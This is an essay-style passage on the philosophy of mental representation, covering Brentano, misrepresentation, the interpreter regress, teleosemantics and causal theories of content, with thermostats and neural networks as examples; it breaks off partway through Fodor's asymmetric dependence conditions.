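# Intentionality and representational content in formal and computational agents

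## What it means for a state to be about something

Intentionality is the property of being about, or directed at, something. Beliefs, hopes, sentences, maps and dials all seem to have it, and river pebbles do not. The position of a fuel gauge's needle is about the petrol in the tank, which is separate from the gauge. If a man believes the baker's is open when it is shut, his belief is still about the baker's. A child's wish for a unicorn is about unicorns, although there are none.

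"Intentionality" is a technical term for the property of being about something. Intending to catch a train is an intentional state, but so are believing, fearing, remembering and loving, and a state can be about something without anyone doing anything on purpose. The property is so familiar in people that it hardly seems puzzling. It seems more so when the supposed beliefs belong to a machine whose every step an engineer can trace, or to an agent that exists only as a few lines of mathematics.

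### Brentano's thesis and the physicalist's puzzle

Modern discussion of intentionality starts with Franz Brentano's *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intentionality* identifies three claims in the book's most famous passage. First, mental states are directed towards things other than themselves. For example, someone who loves must love something, and someone who judges must affirm or deny something. Second, the objects of these states have what Brentano called "intentional inexistence". Third, all and only mental phenomena have this directedness, so it distinguishes the mental from the physical.

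Many readers have misunderstood Brentano's word "inexistence". Crane, in *Brentano on intentionality*, argues that in 1874 Brentano used it to mean that the object exists *in* the mental act, and that it had nothing to do with objects that fail to exist. The idea resembles Aristotle's view that an eye looking at something blue takes on the blueness without the matter. Brentano later became troubled by objects that don't exist, and in an appendix of 1911 he compared thinking with ordinary relations. If one house is larger than another, both houses exist, but when someone thinks of something, "the object of his thinking need not exist at all". He concluded that thinking might be only "quasi-relational".

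Aboutness is puzzling for two reasons. First, a thought can be about something that does not exist. Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if Caesar exists, and the same goes for heating, touching and causing, but anyone can admire Sherlock Holmes. Second, a person can think of the same thing in different ways without realizing it is the same thing. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name the planet Venus, so a probe that lands on Hesperus lands on Phosphorus. But someone who does not know that both names refer to the same planet can believe that Hesperus is shining without believing that Phosphorus is. If beliefs are physical states of a brain or a processor, then some physical state must be connected to its object in a way that does not require the object to exist and that depends on how the thinker identifies it, and it is hard to think of a physical connection like that.

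Brentano wanted to separate the subject-matter of psychology from that of physics, and by "physical phenomena" he meant appearances such as colours and sounds. He did not use his thesis to argue against physicalism, the view that everything is ultimately physical. Crane traces that use to Roderick Chisholm, who in the 1950s recast the thesis as a claim about the logic of sentences and argued from it that physicalism is false. W.V. Quine agreed in 1960 that nobody can define words like "believes" in non-intentional terms, but he concluded that a physicalist should regard such words as baseless.

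Many later physicalists wanted to keep both beliefs and physicalism, so they had to explain how a physical state could be about something. Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* quotes Jerry Fodor's summary of the problem: "If aboutness is real, it must be something else." He meant that aboutness must consist in facts that one can state without using "about", "means" or related words. Fred Dretske described the task as baking a mental cake "using only physical yeast and flour". An engineer who hopes to build a machine with beliefs faces the same restriction whatever her metaphysics, because she has only physical parts to work with.

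### Vehicle, content and error

A representation's vehicle is distinct from its content. The *vehicle* is the physical or formal state that carries the content, such as a needle's angle, a voltage, the value in a register, or a vector of activations in a neural network. The *content* is what the state represents. Philosophers usually specify it by a *correctness condition*, the condition under which the state would be accurate. For example, a gauge needle at half is accurate if and only if the tank is half full.

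Egan illustrates the distinction with an adding machine. The machine has physical states, some of which cause others. A realization function sorts these states into symbols, such as numerals, and an interpretation function assigns a number to each symbol. The machine computes addition if, whenever it is in states that map to *n* and *m*, it goes on to a state that maps to *n* + *m*. For example, states for 2 and 3 cause a state for 5. Only physical states, such as voltages, cause anything in this process, so an engineer could trace all of it without mentioning numbers. For Egan, the problem of intentionality amounts to asking what justifies the interpretation function.

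*Misrepresentation* occurs when a state's content does not fit the facts, as with the man outside the shut baker's. Philosophers commonly require a theory of content to allow for misrepresentation, because states with content have correctness conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of the belief that today is sunny. A state can be that belief only if it is true when the day is sunny and false when it is not. Suppose a theorist proposes that a state represents whatever causes it. One evening a small fox causes in Joan the state that cats usually cause. On this proposal, the state is about foxes as well as cats, so Joan is right even though she has mistaken a fox for a cat. A theory that counts every error as correct in this way cannot explain misrepresentation.

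Egan notes that error also requires a determinate content. If nothing determines whether Joan's state means *cat* or *cat or small fox*, there is no fact about whether she is mistaken. But the test is best read as applying to kinds of state and the systems that produce them, rather than to individual states. The belief that two and two make four is never false, but people who hold it can still get seven times eight wrong.

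### Natural information

Many things carry information without representing anything in this sense. The standard illustration is a pair of examples from Grice's *Meaning* (1957). "Those spots mean measles" is true only if the patient has measles. But "Those three rings on the bell mean that the bus is full" can be true even if the conductor has made a mistake and the bus isn't full. The conductor also meant something by the rings, whereas nobody meant anything by the spots.

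Grice called the first sort of meaning natural, and *natural information* is the reliable correlation that underlies it: smoke with fire, spots with measles, the height of a mercury column with the temperature. Dretske gave a strict definition of what he called indication. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, an event of type R indicates a state of affairs C just when C obtains and

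P(C | R) = 1,

given suitable background conditions. Since C has to obtain, there is no such thing as indicating falsely. Looser definitions ask only that the one event raise the probability of the other, P(C | R) > P(C), and these allow R without C. Dark clouds sometimes pass without rain. But the clouds did raise the chance of rain, and nothing about them was mistaken.

While a fuel gauge works, the angle of its needle varies with the level of petrol and so carries natural information about it. If the needle jams at half while the tank runs dry, the angle no longer correlates with the level and so no longer carries that information, yet any driver would call the reading wrong. Presumably it is wrong relative to what the gauge is for, which theories of function try to explain.

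*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes two people looking at the same scene, one of them through prism glasses that flip the image. The wearer reaches left for an object on the right. Both people's visual states have exactly the same degree of statistical dependence on the scene, because the flip can be reversed and so loses no information. Measuring correlation therefore can't show which one of them is getting the scene wrong.

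The technical literature also uses "representation" in a looser sense. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains that in machine learning the word usually means an internal encoding of data that a model can operate on. In the most permissive usage that Baker and colleagues describe, any non-constant function of some data represents that data, and a person's heart rate represents their excitement. This usage is fine in engineering, but a researcher who says in this sense that a network layer "represents" its input is claiming something closer to Grice's example of spots that mean measles than to his example of bell rings that mean the bus is full. Showing that the layer's state could be false takes further argument.

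### Beliefs and goals

Correctness conditions suit beliefs, perceptions and gauges, but wishes and plans need a slightly different treatment. Elizabeth Anscombe gave one in 1957, using the example of a shopping list. A customer carries a list round a shop and puts the items on it into his bag, while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if the customer's list doesn't match what is in the bag, he should change what is in the bag, whereas the detective should correct his list if it doesn't match.

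John Searle generalised the point under the name *direction of fit*. Beliefs and perceptions have a mind-to-world direction, meaning that they are supposed to match how things are, and a mismatch is a fault in the belief. Desires and intentions have a world-to-mind direction, because the world has to change to match them. The child's wish for a unicorn is therefore unsatisfied rather than false. This is why Egan and others use the term *satisfaction condition*, which covers both the truth of a belief and the fulfilment of a wish.

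Writers on simpler systems draw the same contrast between indicative content, which informs the receiver, and imperative content, which gets the receiver to bring something about. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, notes that some representations carry both kinds at once, which Ruth Millikan named "pushmi-pullyu" representations. He adds that an imperative can be defective in its own way, by being a command that nobody ought to obey. Predicting what an artificial agent will do requires finding out which of its states track its surroundings and which set its targets, since a state with the content *the door is open* could do either.

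### What makes it a representation, and what makes it this one

The examples so far rest on the assumption that certain states have content. A theory has to justify that assumption by explaining what makes a state represent anything at all (the *representational status question*) and what makes it represent one thing in particular (the *content-determination question*).

The number of rings in a tree trunk correlates with the tree's age, and a forester can use them to work it out. But nothing in the tree reads the rings, as Martínez remarks, and they represent nothing *to* the tree. This is a doubt about status, or whether something is a representation at all. By contrast, most neuroscientists accept that place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location, represent something, but they want a principled reason for saying that the cells represent places and not days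 of the week. On the question of status, theorists agree that pebbles represent nothing and that some of the activity in the visual system does represent something. They disagree about many cases in between, including the alarm calls of vervet monkeys and chemical signalling among bacteria.

Both questions come up in an invented case from Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). Lucie applies for a mortgage, and a neural network called SmartCredit returns the number 550. The bank tells her that this is her credit score and that it is very poor. Lucie asks what *makes* the number an assessment of her creditworthiness, which is the content-determination question. The program as first written cannot settle this, since the bank admits that the same program, trained on other data, could have assessed people's political affiliation or their favourite films. Lucie then points to a neuron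 in the middle of the network whose output begins with 13,483 and asks what *that* number means. The bank replies that it doesn't mean anything by itself and that only the network as a whole does, which is a position on status that the bank doesn't argue for.

Someone might have a good account of why a frog's visual state counts as a representation and still be unable to say whether it is about flies or about small dark moving things. Some philosophers, including Nicholas Shea, think that whether a state represents and what it represents have to be tackled together, while others treat the two questions as largely independent.

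### Computational agents

In the broad sense usual in AI, an agent is anything that acts in an environment. *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, the opening section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook, gives worms, thermostats, companies and countries as examples. An agent is *computational* if its decisions can be broken down into primitive operations that a physical device could carry out.

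A later section of the textbook, *Agents and Environments*, makes this exact. Let *P* be the set of possible inputs, or percepts, *S* the set of internal states, and *C* the set of outputs, or commands. Two functions then specify the agent's controller:

remember: *S* × *P* → *S*

command: *S* × *P* → *C*

The first is the update rule, which takes the current state and input and gives the next state. The second takes the same pair and gives the output.

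A thermostat with a little memory fits the definition. Its inputs are temperature readings, its two internal states are *on* and *off*, and its outputs are *heat* and *stop*. Below 19 degrees it issues *heat* and moves to *on*. Above 21 it issues *stop* and moves to *off*. In between, it stays in its current state and repeats the matching command. At 20 degrees, it issues *heat* if it was *on* and *stop* if it was *off*. The definition needs internal states because the input alone does not determine the output.

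Poole and Mackworth call the members of *S* "belief states", but they use the term broadly enough to include a counter that keeps the agent's place in a fixed list of instructions. The two functions don't determine what any state is about. If we relabel the readings as prices and the commands as *buy* and *wait*, the same functions describe a trading program that starts buying below 19 dollars and stops above 21.

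The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that machines as simple as thermostats "can be said to have beliefs". He held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine.

Suppose someone leaves a lamp burning under the thermostat's sensor, so the sensor is at 23 degrees while the room is at 15, and the heating stays off. The thermostat is in error if its state is about the room, but correct if its state is about the sensor. If the thermostat is only a switch, neither description applies. The natural reply is that the state is about the room because the people who installed the thermostat wanted a warm room. On this view, the state has *derived intentionality*, meaning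 that it is about something because other minds gave it that meaning, as they did with printed words and fuel gauges. *Original intentionality* is aboutness that comes from no other mind.

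## Why a representation seems to need an interpreter, and the regress this starts

If the thermostat's state is about the room because the people who installed it wanted a warm room, then its content depends on the content of their wishes, which must already be about the room. But if physicalism is true, their wishes are physical states too, and it is unclear why they don't need an interpreter if the thermostat's state does. If someone else interpreted the installers' brains, the same question would arise about that person.

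The argument behind this worry has three premises:

1. A vehicle has a content only under an interpretation.
2. An interpretation has to come from something that grasps it.
3. Grasping an interpretation means having a further representation, with a vehicle and a content of its own.

The further representation needs an interpretation (premise 1), something must grasp that interpretation (premise 2), and grasping it takes yet another representation (premise 3). Each premise is plausible on its own. The same functions describe a thermostat and a trading program, which suggests that a vehicle doesn't determine its own content. Printed words mean what they do because people understand them. And a driver who understands that a needle at half means a half-full tank presumably believes that it does, and a belief is a representation. The argument also assumes that the further representation is always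 distinct from the one it interprets, since the series would stop at its first member if a representation could interpret itself.

Some infinite series are harmless. The physicist Jochen Szangolies, replying to readers of an essay on the regress, contrasts it with the feedback from a microphone placed too near its loudspeaker. The sound can be picked up and amplified again indefinitely, but the first squeal doesn't depend on the later ones. In the interpreter series, the first vehicle has content only if the second does, and the second only if the third does, so nothing has content unless the infinite series is complete. Szangolies likens this to an algorithm that calls itself before it produces any output, and so never produces any. A brain also has only finitely many states, so it can't contain the series.

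### The inner observer

The oldest version of the regress concerns perception. Suppose that seeing an apple means having a picture of it in the brain. A picture is no use unless someone looks at it, so the theory needs an observer inside the head, a *homunculus* or little man, whose own seeing then needs explaining. Gilbert Ryle applied the regress to intelligent action in 1949, arguing that if every intelligent act required a prior intelligent act of working out what to do, nobody could ever begin.

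Guest and Martin (2025), in *Are Neurocognitive Representations ‘Small Cakes’?*, argue that neuroscientists still rely on the little man, though nobody now believes in him. The title comes from Dretske's remark that a recipe for a cake cannot list a cake, even a small one, among the ingredients. Their main case is the *cognitive map*. In 1948 the psychologist Edward Tolman proposed that rats navigate using something like a map of their surroundings, and later researchers connected the map with place cells in the hippocampus. Guest and Martin ask who makes this map and who reads it. To use a paper map, a walker has to recognise landmarks, work out where she is and plan a route. Those abilities make up a large part of navigation, so a theory that explains navigation by a map but leaves out the reader assumes most of what it is meant to explain.

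They also doubt the usual evidence for representation, which is correlation. Researchers find that brain recordings correlate with an animal's location and conclude that the brain represents the location. But the temperature and moisture of a brick in an outside wall correlate with the weather, and few people would conclude that the brick represents the weather. In both cases, the scientist is the one who interprets the correlation.

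This is a good objection to a theory that stops at the correlation, but a theory can also specify the reader. A warehouse robot might store a grid of free and blocked squares, number each free square by how many steps it is from the goal, and always move to a neighbouring square with a lower number. The robot uses a map, although no part of it understands maps. Russell Epstein and colleagues, whom Guest and Martin quote, say that an animal would need two mechanisms to do something similar, one that ties map coordinates to features it can perceive and one that plans a route. Guest and Martin answer that nobody has found these yet. They would let neuroscientists keep the term "cognitive map", provided they treat the map as something to be explained until they can specify its vehicle and the computations that use it.

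### Rules that need further rules

In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a problem that remains even when the reader is an ordinary person. What makes it correct to walk in the direction a signpost's tip points, rather than the other way? One could add the rule "go where the tip points", but someone could misapply that rule too, and so could any rule for applying it be misapplied. The inner observer was supposed to do the looking, but even a cleverer observer would not supply a standard of correct reading, because whatever he consulted would be another sign to interpret.

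Saul Kripke sharpened the problem in 1982. Imagine a woman who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she says 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant *quus*, a function that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her past answers fit both functions. She might protest that she learned to add by counting two heaps together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way, so that it gives 5 for any heap made by joining two heaps when one of them has 57 or more items. (A few years earlier, Hilary Putnam had dismissed explanations of what fixes reference as "just more theory", itself in need of interpretation.)

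Kripke thought that her dispositions couldn't settle the matter, even though she was always disposed to say 125. They show what she would say, whereas meaning addition determines what she *ought* to say, and people are disposed to make mistakes. She also has no dispositions for numbers too long for anyone to take in. An adding machine raises the same problem, because it has a limited number of digits and sometimes breaks. Its behaviour, including its breakdowns, doesn't show whether it is computing addition imperfectly or some odder function perfectly.

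Wittgenstein rejected premise 3. He held that people can grasp a rule without a further interpretation, and that this grasp shows in how they apply the rule within a practice of training and correction. Kripke took this to mean that no fact about the woman considered alone makes her mean addition. On this view, other people are entitled to say that she means it as long as her answers agree with theirs. This stops the regress, but the other people must be able to recognise agreement, which seems to be a representational ability. The account is also hard to apply to an animal that lives alone.

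### Encodings and borrowed content

In Morse code, three dots stand for "s". The code is useful because a telegraph wire can carry dots but not letters, but the dots mean "s" only because people already know the dots, the letter and the pairing between them. Bickhard (2009), in *The interactivist model*, calls such representations *encodings*. An encoding borrows its content from another representation and puts it in a different form. That other representation may also be an encoding, as when a computer stores Morse signals as binary digits, but the chain has to start with a representation whose content is not borrowed. Bickhard concludes that encodings cannot be the basic kind of representation.

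The argument also applies to signals that, unlike Morse, are not conventions. A count of neutrinos in a mine carries information about fusion in the sun by a law of nature, but Bickhard argues that it encodes the fusion only for physicists who already know about neutrinos, fusion and the connection between them. He says the same about activity in the optic nerve. Nothing in that activity indicates that it corresponds to anything, and it corresponds to too many things: the table in front of the eyes, the light from the table, the retina, the table a moment ago, and the supernova that made the table's atoms. Adding readers would not help if they could only exchange one code for another.

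Bickhard explains the regress by distinguishing internal from external relations. A relation is internal to a thing if the thing could not be what it is without that relation. An arc of a circle, for example, could not be that arc without its relation to the circle's centre. The relation between three dots and the letter "s" is external, since the same dots could have stood for "t". If all contents were related to their vehicles externally, something would have to add each content and understand that it had done so, which restarts the regress. Bickhard therefore requires that the content of basic representations be internal to them, and so denies premise 1 for those representations. He also requires that a system be able, at least sometimes, to detect its own errors, because otherwise it could not learn from them. The system could not check a content that existed only in an outside observer's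 description.

Someone who thinks that causes or history determine content can accept that content is external but deny that anyone needs to understand it. A man becomes an uncle when his sister has a child, whether or not anybody knows. Being about tables might also be an external relation that holds whether or not anyone grasps it. Detecting errors may not require access to content either. An animal that expects food behind a door can change its behaviour when it finds none, as long as its expectation and later perception interact in the right way.

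Bickhard's own account starts from what he calls functional presuppositions, the conditions that must hold for a process to help keep an organism alive. His example of a simple organism is a bacterium that swims when it is heading towards more sugar and tumbles when it is heading towards less. Swimming helps only if there is more sugar ahead, the bacterium can digest it, and nothing poisonous is mixed in. Something more must therefore determine which of these conditions is the representational content.

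### The missing map-reader

Many people explain belief by comparing it to a map and the world to the territory. Abram Demski, in the essay *Teleosemantics!*, argues that this comparison commits a homunculus fallacy. Ink on paper means something because people make and read maps, but they need beliefs to do so, and beliefs are what the comparison was supposed to explain. Unlike theories of an inner observer, the map comparison doesn't mention an observer, and people who use it usually forget that it needs one.

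A defender may deny premise 2 by saying that the map corresponds to the territory whether or not anyone reads it, and that a reader only uses the correspondence. Demski has several objections. If the map corresponds to the territory by carrying probabilistic information about it, then the correspondence depends on someone's point of view, because probabilities do. The same applies if pieces of the map correspond to "pieces of reality", because someone has to divide reality into pieces. And if the map is about whatever it fits best, then accidental resemblances will count as aboutness and false beliefs will be hard to explain. For example, a blindfolded person who thinks she is in London when she is in Paris may have a detailed mental map of her surroundings that is wrong throughout. It is still a map of the London streets she thinks are around her, however well it fits Paris.

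The objection about probability is weaker than the others. Tree rings would correlate with age in a forest that nobody ever visited, and someone who understands probabilities as frequencies can say so without assuming a point of view. The Paris case is more serious, although Demski concedes that a defender could appeal to the years in which the person's beliefs did fit her surroundings. Demski's proposal, which is a theory of function, replaces the ordinary map with something like "a self-drawing map", where the process that makes the map accurate is part of the picture and determines what the map is about.

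### Ever simpler sub-agents

Daniel Dennett accepted homunculi on the condition that each be stupider than the one it helps to explain. In *Brainstorms* (1978) he described how an AI designer might start with a system that she says understands its task, and divide it into sub-agents, each with a smaller task that takes less understanding. She then divides those in turn until she reaches agents that only have to answer yes or no, which she can replace with switches.

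Adding shows how this works. A clerk who can add 27 and 15 could hand the job to a row of junior clerks, one for each column, who add two digits and pass on any carry. If the numbers are in binary, each junior clerk needs only a short table. Two 0s give 0, a 0 and a 1 give 1, and two 1s give 0 with 1 to carry. If there is a carry from the previous column, the clerk uses the table a second time. A clerk who can only tell 0 from 1 could do this, and so could a few transistors. At the bottom level, nothing grasps anything by means of a further representation, so premise 3 fails there and the series ends after finitely many steps.

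Dennett thought that "if the program works" then the theory behind it can have no homunculi left. Guest and Martin reject this inference. If a recipe for a cake is to buy one from a confectioner, following it will produce a cake but won't explain baking. Similarly, a program may work because people labelled its training data or corrected its outputs, in which case it relies on human understanding that the theory doesn't explain. Guest and Martin also describe a formal version of this problem, which they name after the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij. A theorist may model something that people do easily as computing a function that can't feasibly be computed. The model then looks complete, but one of its parts has an ability that nobody has explained.

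Both sides are partly right. When a program runs unaided, its behaviour doesn't require an inner understander, because the transistors produce all of it. But the program's success doesn't settle whether its states are *about* numbers, or whether people work the way it does. Dennett's hierarchy has a related gap. If the switches at the bottom have a little content, he should explain where it came from. If they have none, content appears somewhere between the switches and the clerk, and dividing up the tasks doesn't show where or why. Dennett's answer was that a system has beliefs if treating it as a believer predicts its behaviour well, but this is a separate theory and needs its own defence.

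### Use without understanding

A more direct reply is to deny premise 2 and hold that an interpretation can consist in what a mechanism does with a representational vehicle. Bickhard discusses an example from Robert Cummins that shows how this might work. A toy car has a slot for a card with a wavy groove cut in it. As the card moves through the slot, a peg follows the groove and turns the front wheels. If the groove has the right shape, the car steers itself through a maze with only the peg to "read" the card.

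Cummins held that the groove represents the maze because the two have the same structure. Bickhard objects that a different car might ignore the groove and respond to changes of magnetisation along the card, and the same card would have a different structure for that car. So the card's role depends on how something reads it, as one would expect from premise 1. But the reader can be a peg or a magnetic sensor, neither of which has to grasp anything. Ruth Millikan calls such a mechanism the *consumer* of the representation.

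How a mechanism uses a representation does not determine what would make the representation correct. Suppose the car hits a wall. The card is wrong if it was supposed to get the car through the maze, but right if someone put the car there to hit the wall at exactly that spot. The peg turns the wheels in the same way in both cases. Kripke's point about dispositions applies here too, since the facts about what a mechanism does with a representation include everything it does when it goes wrong. Anyone who appeals to use to stop the regress also needs to say what the mechanism is for, and to explain how it can have a purpose that does not come from a designer.

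### A representation that uses itself

Szangolies accepts that a representation needs a user but argues that the representation can be its own user. He takes his model from a puzzle about reproduction. Some people in the seventeenth century believed that a sperm cell contained a tiny, fully formed human. To have children, that human would have to contain even tinier humans, and so on. A machine that builds a copy of itself from a blueprint seems to face a similar problem. As *The Algorithmic Origins of Life* (2012) explains, a complete blueprint of the machine would have to include the blueprint the machine carries, which would have to include another.

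The mathematician John von Neumann solved this by having the machine use the blueprint in two ways. His design has a constructor *U*, which builds any machine *X* when given a description *d*(*X*), a copier *K*, which duplicates any description without following it, and a supervisor *S*, which switches between the two. Call the three together *N*. With only the new products on the right of each arrow, the steps are:

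*U* + *d*(*X*) → *X*

*K* + *d*(*X*) → *d*(*X*)

*N* + *d*(*N*) → *N* + *d*(*N*)

The description *d*(*N*) covers only the constructor, the copier and the supervisor. It doesn't have to contain itself, because the constructor follows it to build a new *N* and the copier then gives the new machine a copy. *The Algorithmic Origins of Life* notes that, roughly speaking, all known life has the same three components, although von Neumann designed his before the discoveries of modern molecular biology.

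Szangolies proposes that something similar happens in thought. He imagines a brain that works as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state according to fixed rules, with self-copying patterns living on the grid. What the organism senses changes the conditions on the grid, and the patterns that suit those conditions multiply. A successful pattern therefore carries information about the organism's surroundings. It can also read its own description, and it uses that description to copy itself and to guide the organism's behaviour. Szangolies compares it to a picture that can look at itself. He presents this only as an account of aboutness and does not claim that such a brain would be conscious.

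The proposal shows that a system can read a complete description of itself without an infinite nest of descriptions, but it does less to explain content. The constructor reads the description only in the sense that the description causes it to build one thing rather than another, much as the groove moves the peg. If this counts as interpretation, then the peg interprets too, and premise 2 was already false without any self-copying. If it doesn't count, it is hard to see how applying the process to the pattern itself would turn it into interpretation. The proposal must also explain how a pattern that describes itself comes to represent the apple on the table. It connects the two through selection, since the apple helped to set up the conditions that select the patterns, but a theorist could appeal to selection without any self-reading. Szangolies sees a danger in appealing to selection. When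 a reader suggested that the brain selects whichever pattern best matches the world, he objected that the brain would then need a representation of the world to compare the patterns with.

### Explaining the first representation

The replies so far concern what gives a state its content now. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, asks how a physical system that represents nothing could begin to represent something, and argues that current theories cannot explain this without assuming a system that already represents things. Wu thinks the question is now pressing because language models perform well, though it is unclear whether they have gone through this transition.

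Wu is interested in states that meet three conditions. They are directed at some target, the system's operations on them are sensitive to what they are about, and they can be wrong in a way that the system's own organisation registers, not just an observer. Wu examines five frameworks, and the charge is clearest against Jerry Fodor's language of thought, the theory that thinking is computation over symbols in the head. Suppose people learn a concept by testing hypotheses about what it applies to. To frame the hypothesis "this is a cat", a learner must already have the concept *cat*, so testing hypotheses cannot explain how anyone first acquired it. Fodor accepted this and concluded that basic concepts are innate. Wu replies that this moves the question to how evolution first produced creatures with innate concepts.

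Wu generalises this into a regress of explanations. An explanation of how a system first acquired some representation uses a concept that applies only to systems that already have some representational organisation. A second explanation then has to account for that organisation, but it uses another concept of the same sort. Wu claims that no finite sequence of explanations built from the vocabulary of the five frameworks reaches one free of such concepts. The interpreter regress goes from each representation to its reader, whereas this one goes back through earlier stages in the origin of representation. Wu allows that it could also be called a "deferral", since the claim is only that each explanation postpones the problem. A successful theory would have to describe the system before the transition without concepts that presuppose representation, and make the transition intelligible in those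 terms.

Teleosemantics, on which content depends on functions and functions depend on natural selection, is the hardest case for Wu's thesis. Wu accepts that natural selection is not itself representational, but argues that teleosemantics presupposes representation in the "downstream use" of a state. On Wu's account, selection can give a state content only if the organism already uses the state to guide behaviour, and using it that way is already using it as a representation.

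Bickhard's bacterium might have evolved as follows. In some ancestor, a molecule inside the cell happens to become more common when sugar is nearby. A mutation makes this molecule slow the cell's tumbling. Cells with the mutation spend more time near sugar and divide more often, and after many generations almost every cell has the mechanism. According to teleosemantics, the mechanism now has a function, and a high level of the molecule is an error when there is no sugar. The description of the ancestor includes only a correlation, a chemical effect and a difference in rates of division. The molecule affects the tumbling, but the ancestor doesn't use it *as* a representation of anything. So the story meets Wu's first condition, and Wu's charge succeeds only if "use" already means representational use, which a defender of teleosemantics has no reason to grant.

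Bickhard makes a related charge of circularity. He argues that the new trait must have been useful before selection could favour it, and that usefulness is already a normative notion. But selection needs only a difference in how many descendants the cells leave. If contributing to an organism's survival is enough for normativity, as Bickhard holds, then the early trait had some normativity, but this did not require the cell to represent anything.

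Wu also replies that a physical description never explains why the states it describes *count* as representations. A defender of teleosemantics will answer that to be a representation is to have this sort of history, much as to be water is to be H₂O. Counterexamples could show that this claim is false, but it isn't circular.

The bacterium may still not meet all three of Wu's marks. It lacks the third, because nothing in the cell registers that the molecule is at the wrong level, and teleosemantics would still need to explain how organisms came to monitor their own states. The second mark, sensitivity to content, is ambiguous. If it means that a mechanism must respond to what a state is about as well as to the state's physical properties, then no physical system has it, since even an adding machine responds only to voltages. If it means only that the mechanism exists because the state correlated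 with sugar, the bacterium has it. On this weaker reading, Wu has shown that teleosemantics doesn't yet explain self-monitoring, not that it presupposes representation.

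## Why matching or tracking the world does not settle content

One way to stop the regress was to say that a state is about something because of a relation that holds whether or not anyone grasps it, just as a man can be an uncle without knowing it. Philosophers have mostly proposed that a state is about whatever causes it, whatever it carries statistical information about, or whatever has the same structure. A physicalist can accept all three relations. But to explain content, a relation must pick out one content rather than many, and it must allow that content to be false.

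### Tracking and the disjunction problem

Causation attracted philosophers partly because resemblance explains so poorly what a representation is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a photograph of Judy that looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy. It is a photograph of Judy because she was in front of the camera. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, points out that resemblance, unlike representation, is symmetric. A sitter resembles her portrait but does not represent it.

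Fodor named the simplest causal theory the *crude causal theory*. According to this theory, a type of mental symbol means whatever property reliably causes its tokens, or individual occurrences.

If a state's content is whatever it correlates with best, no token of that state can be false. This is the *disjunction problem*. Suppose Joan, who mistook a small fox for a cat, is in state *R* a hundred times in a year, ninety times because of a cat and ten times because of a small fox in bad light. *R* correlates imperfectly with the presence of a cat, but perfectly with the presence of either a cat or a small fox in bad light. On this view, *R* means *cat or small fox in bad light*, so Joan was right all ten times she saw a fox. Any other cause of *R*, such as a cushion on a dark sofa, would be added to the disjunction in the same way.

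Cummins points out in *Covariance II* that even an occasional cause is reliable if the circumstances are described in enough detail, because a fox at the same distance in the same light would cause the state again. A defender therefore can't exclude foxes just because they cause the state only now and then. Some errors are also systematic. If a man always mistakes shrews for mice, shrews very reliably cause the same state in him that mice do.

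The problem also arises when nobody has made a mistake. The question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" makes people think of dogs, but their thoughts are about dogs, not the question. And whenever the sight of a dog causes a thought, it does so through a pattern on the retina, which causes the thought at least as reliably as the dog does.

An obvious repair is to count only causes that operate in normal conditions, such as good light and close range. This excludes foxes at dusk but not the retinal patterns that dogs produce whenever there is enough light to see them. It also requires a way to specify which conditions are normal. Fodor compares a thermometer with a coin in his pocket. The coin's diameter varies with the temperature of the air and with the temperature of his body, and he sees no grounds for saying that it represents one of them while the other is a background condition.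 People can make this distinction for the thermometer, but only because they know what thermometers are for.

### Dretske's definition of indication

Dretske began with indication, which is stricter than causation because the signal has to make a state of affairs certain. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives the full definition from his book of 1981. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if

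P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1 and P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1,

where *k* is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. The *k* is there because the same signal can tell one person more than another. A chess player who learns that her opponent's knight is not on a certain square also learns where it is, if she knows that it had only one other place to go.

Dretske had several reasons for requiring a probability of 1. If 0.91 were enough, information could be lost along a chain even though every link met that threshold. For example, if a message makes it 0.91 probable that a bell is ringing, and the ringing makes it 0.91 probable that someone is at the door, the message might make it only about 0.83 probable that someone is at the door (0.91 × 0.91). A signal could also carry the information that a thing is *F* and the information that it is *G*, but not the information that it is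 both. And someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know that it is red.

The connection must also be lawful. A thermometer in one room carries no information about the room next door, even if both are at 22 degrees, because it would give the same reading if the other room were colder. This requirement lets Dretske distinguish properties that merely happen to go together. If all the spheres in some area happen to be plastic, a state can depend on a thing's being a sphere without depending on its being plastic. Information is therefore fine-grained in some of the ways belief is, but not all. No signal could depend on where Hesperus is without depending on where Phosphorus is, but a person can have a belief about one and not the other.

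Since nothing can indicate falsely, Dretske added an account of learning to explain false belief. During training, a teacher ensures that only dogs in plain view cause a certain state in the pupil, and the state thereby comes to mean *dog*. If a fox causes that state after training, the state is false.

Fodor objects that Dretske's theory must also count what *would* have happened during training. If a fox causes the state now, then a fox that wandered in during training would have caused it too, so the training connected the state with *dog or fox* rather than just *dog*. Replying that the teacher would have corrected the pupil makes the content depend on what the teacher wanted the pupil to learn, and the teacher's wants already have content. It is also hard to say when learning a concept stops and using it begins. In later work Dretske relied more heavily on function.

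### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor proposed a repair that does without training or normal conditions. His idea was that some causal connections exist only because of others. Foxes cause the state that means *dog* only because dogs do, whereas dogs would still cause it if foxes did not. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the theory, a symbol "X" means X if:

1. It is a law that Xs cause "X"s.
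2. Anything else that causes "X"s does so only because Xs do, and the dependence does not also run the other way.
3. The dependence holds at a given time, and is not just a matter of history.

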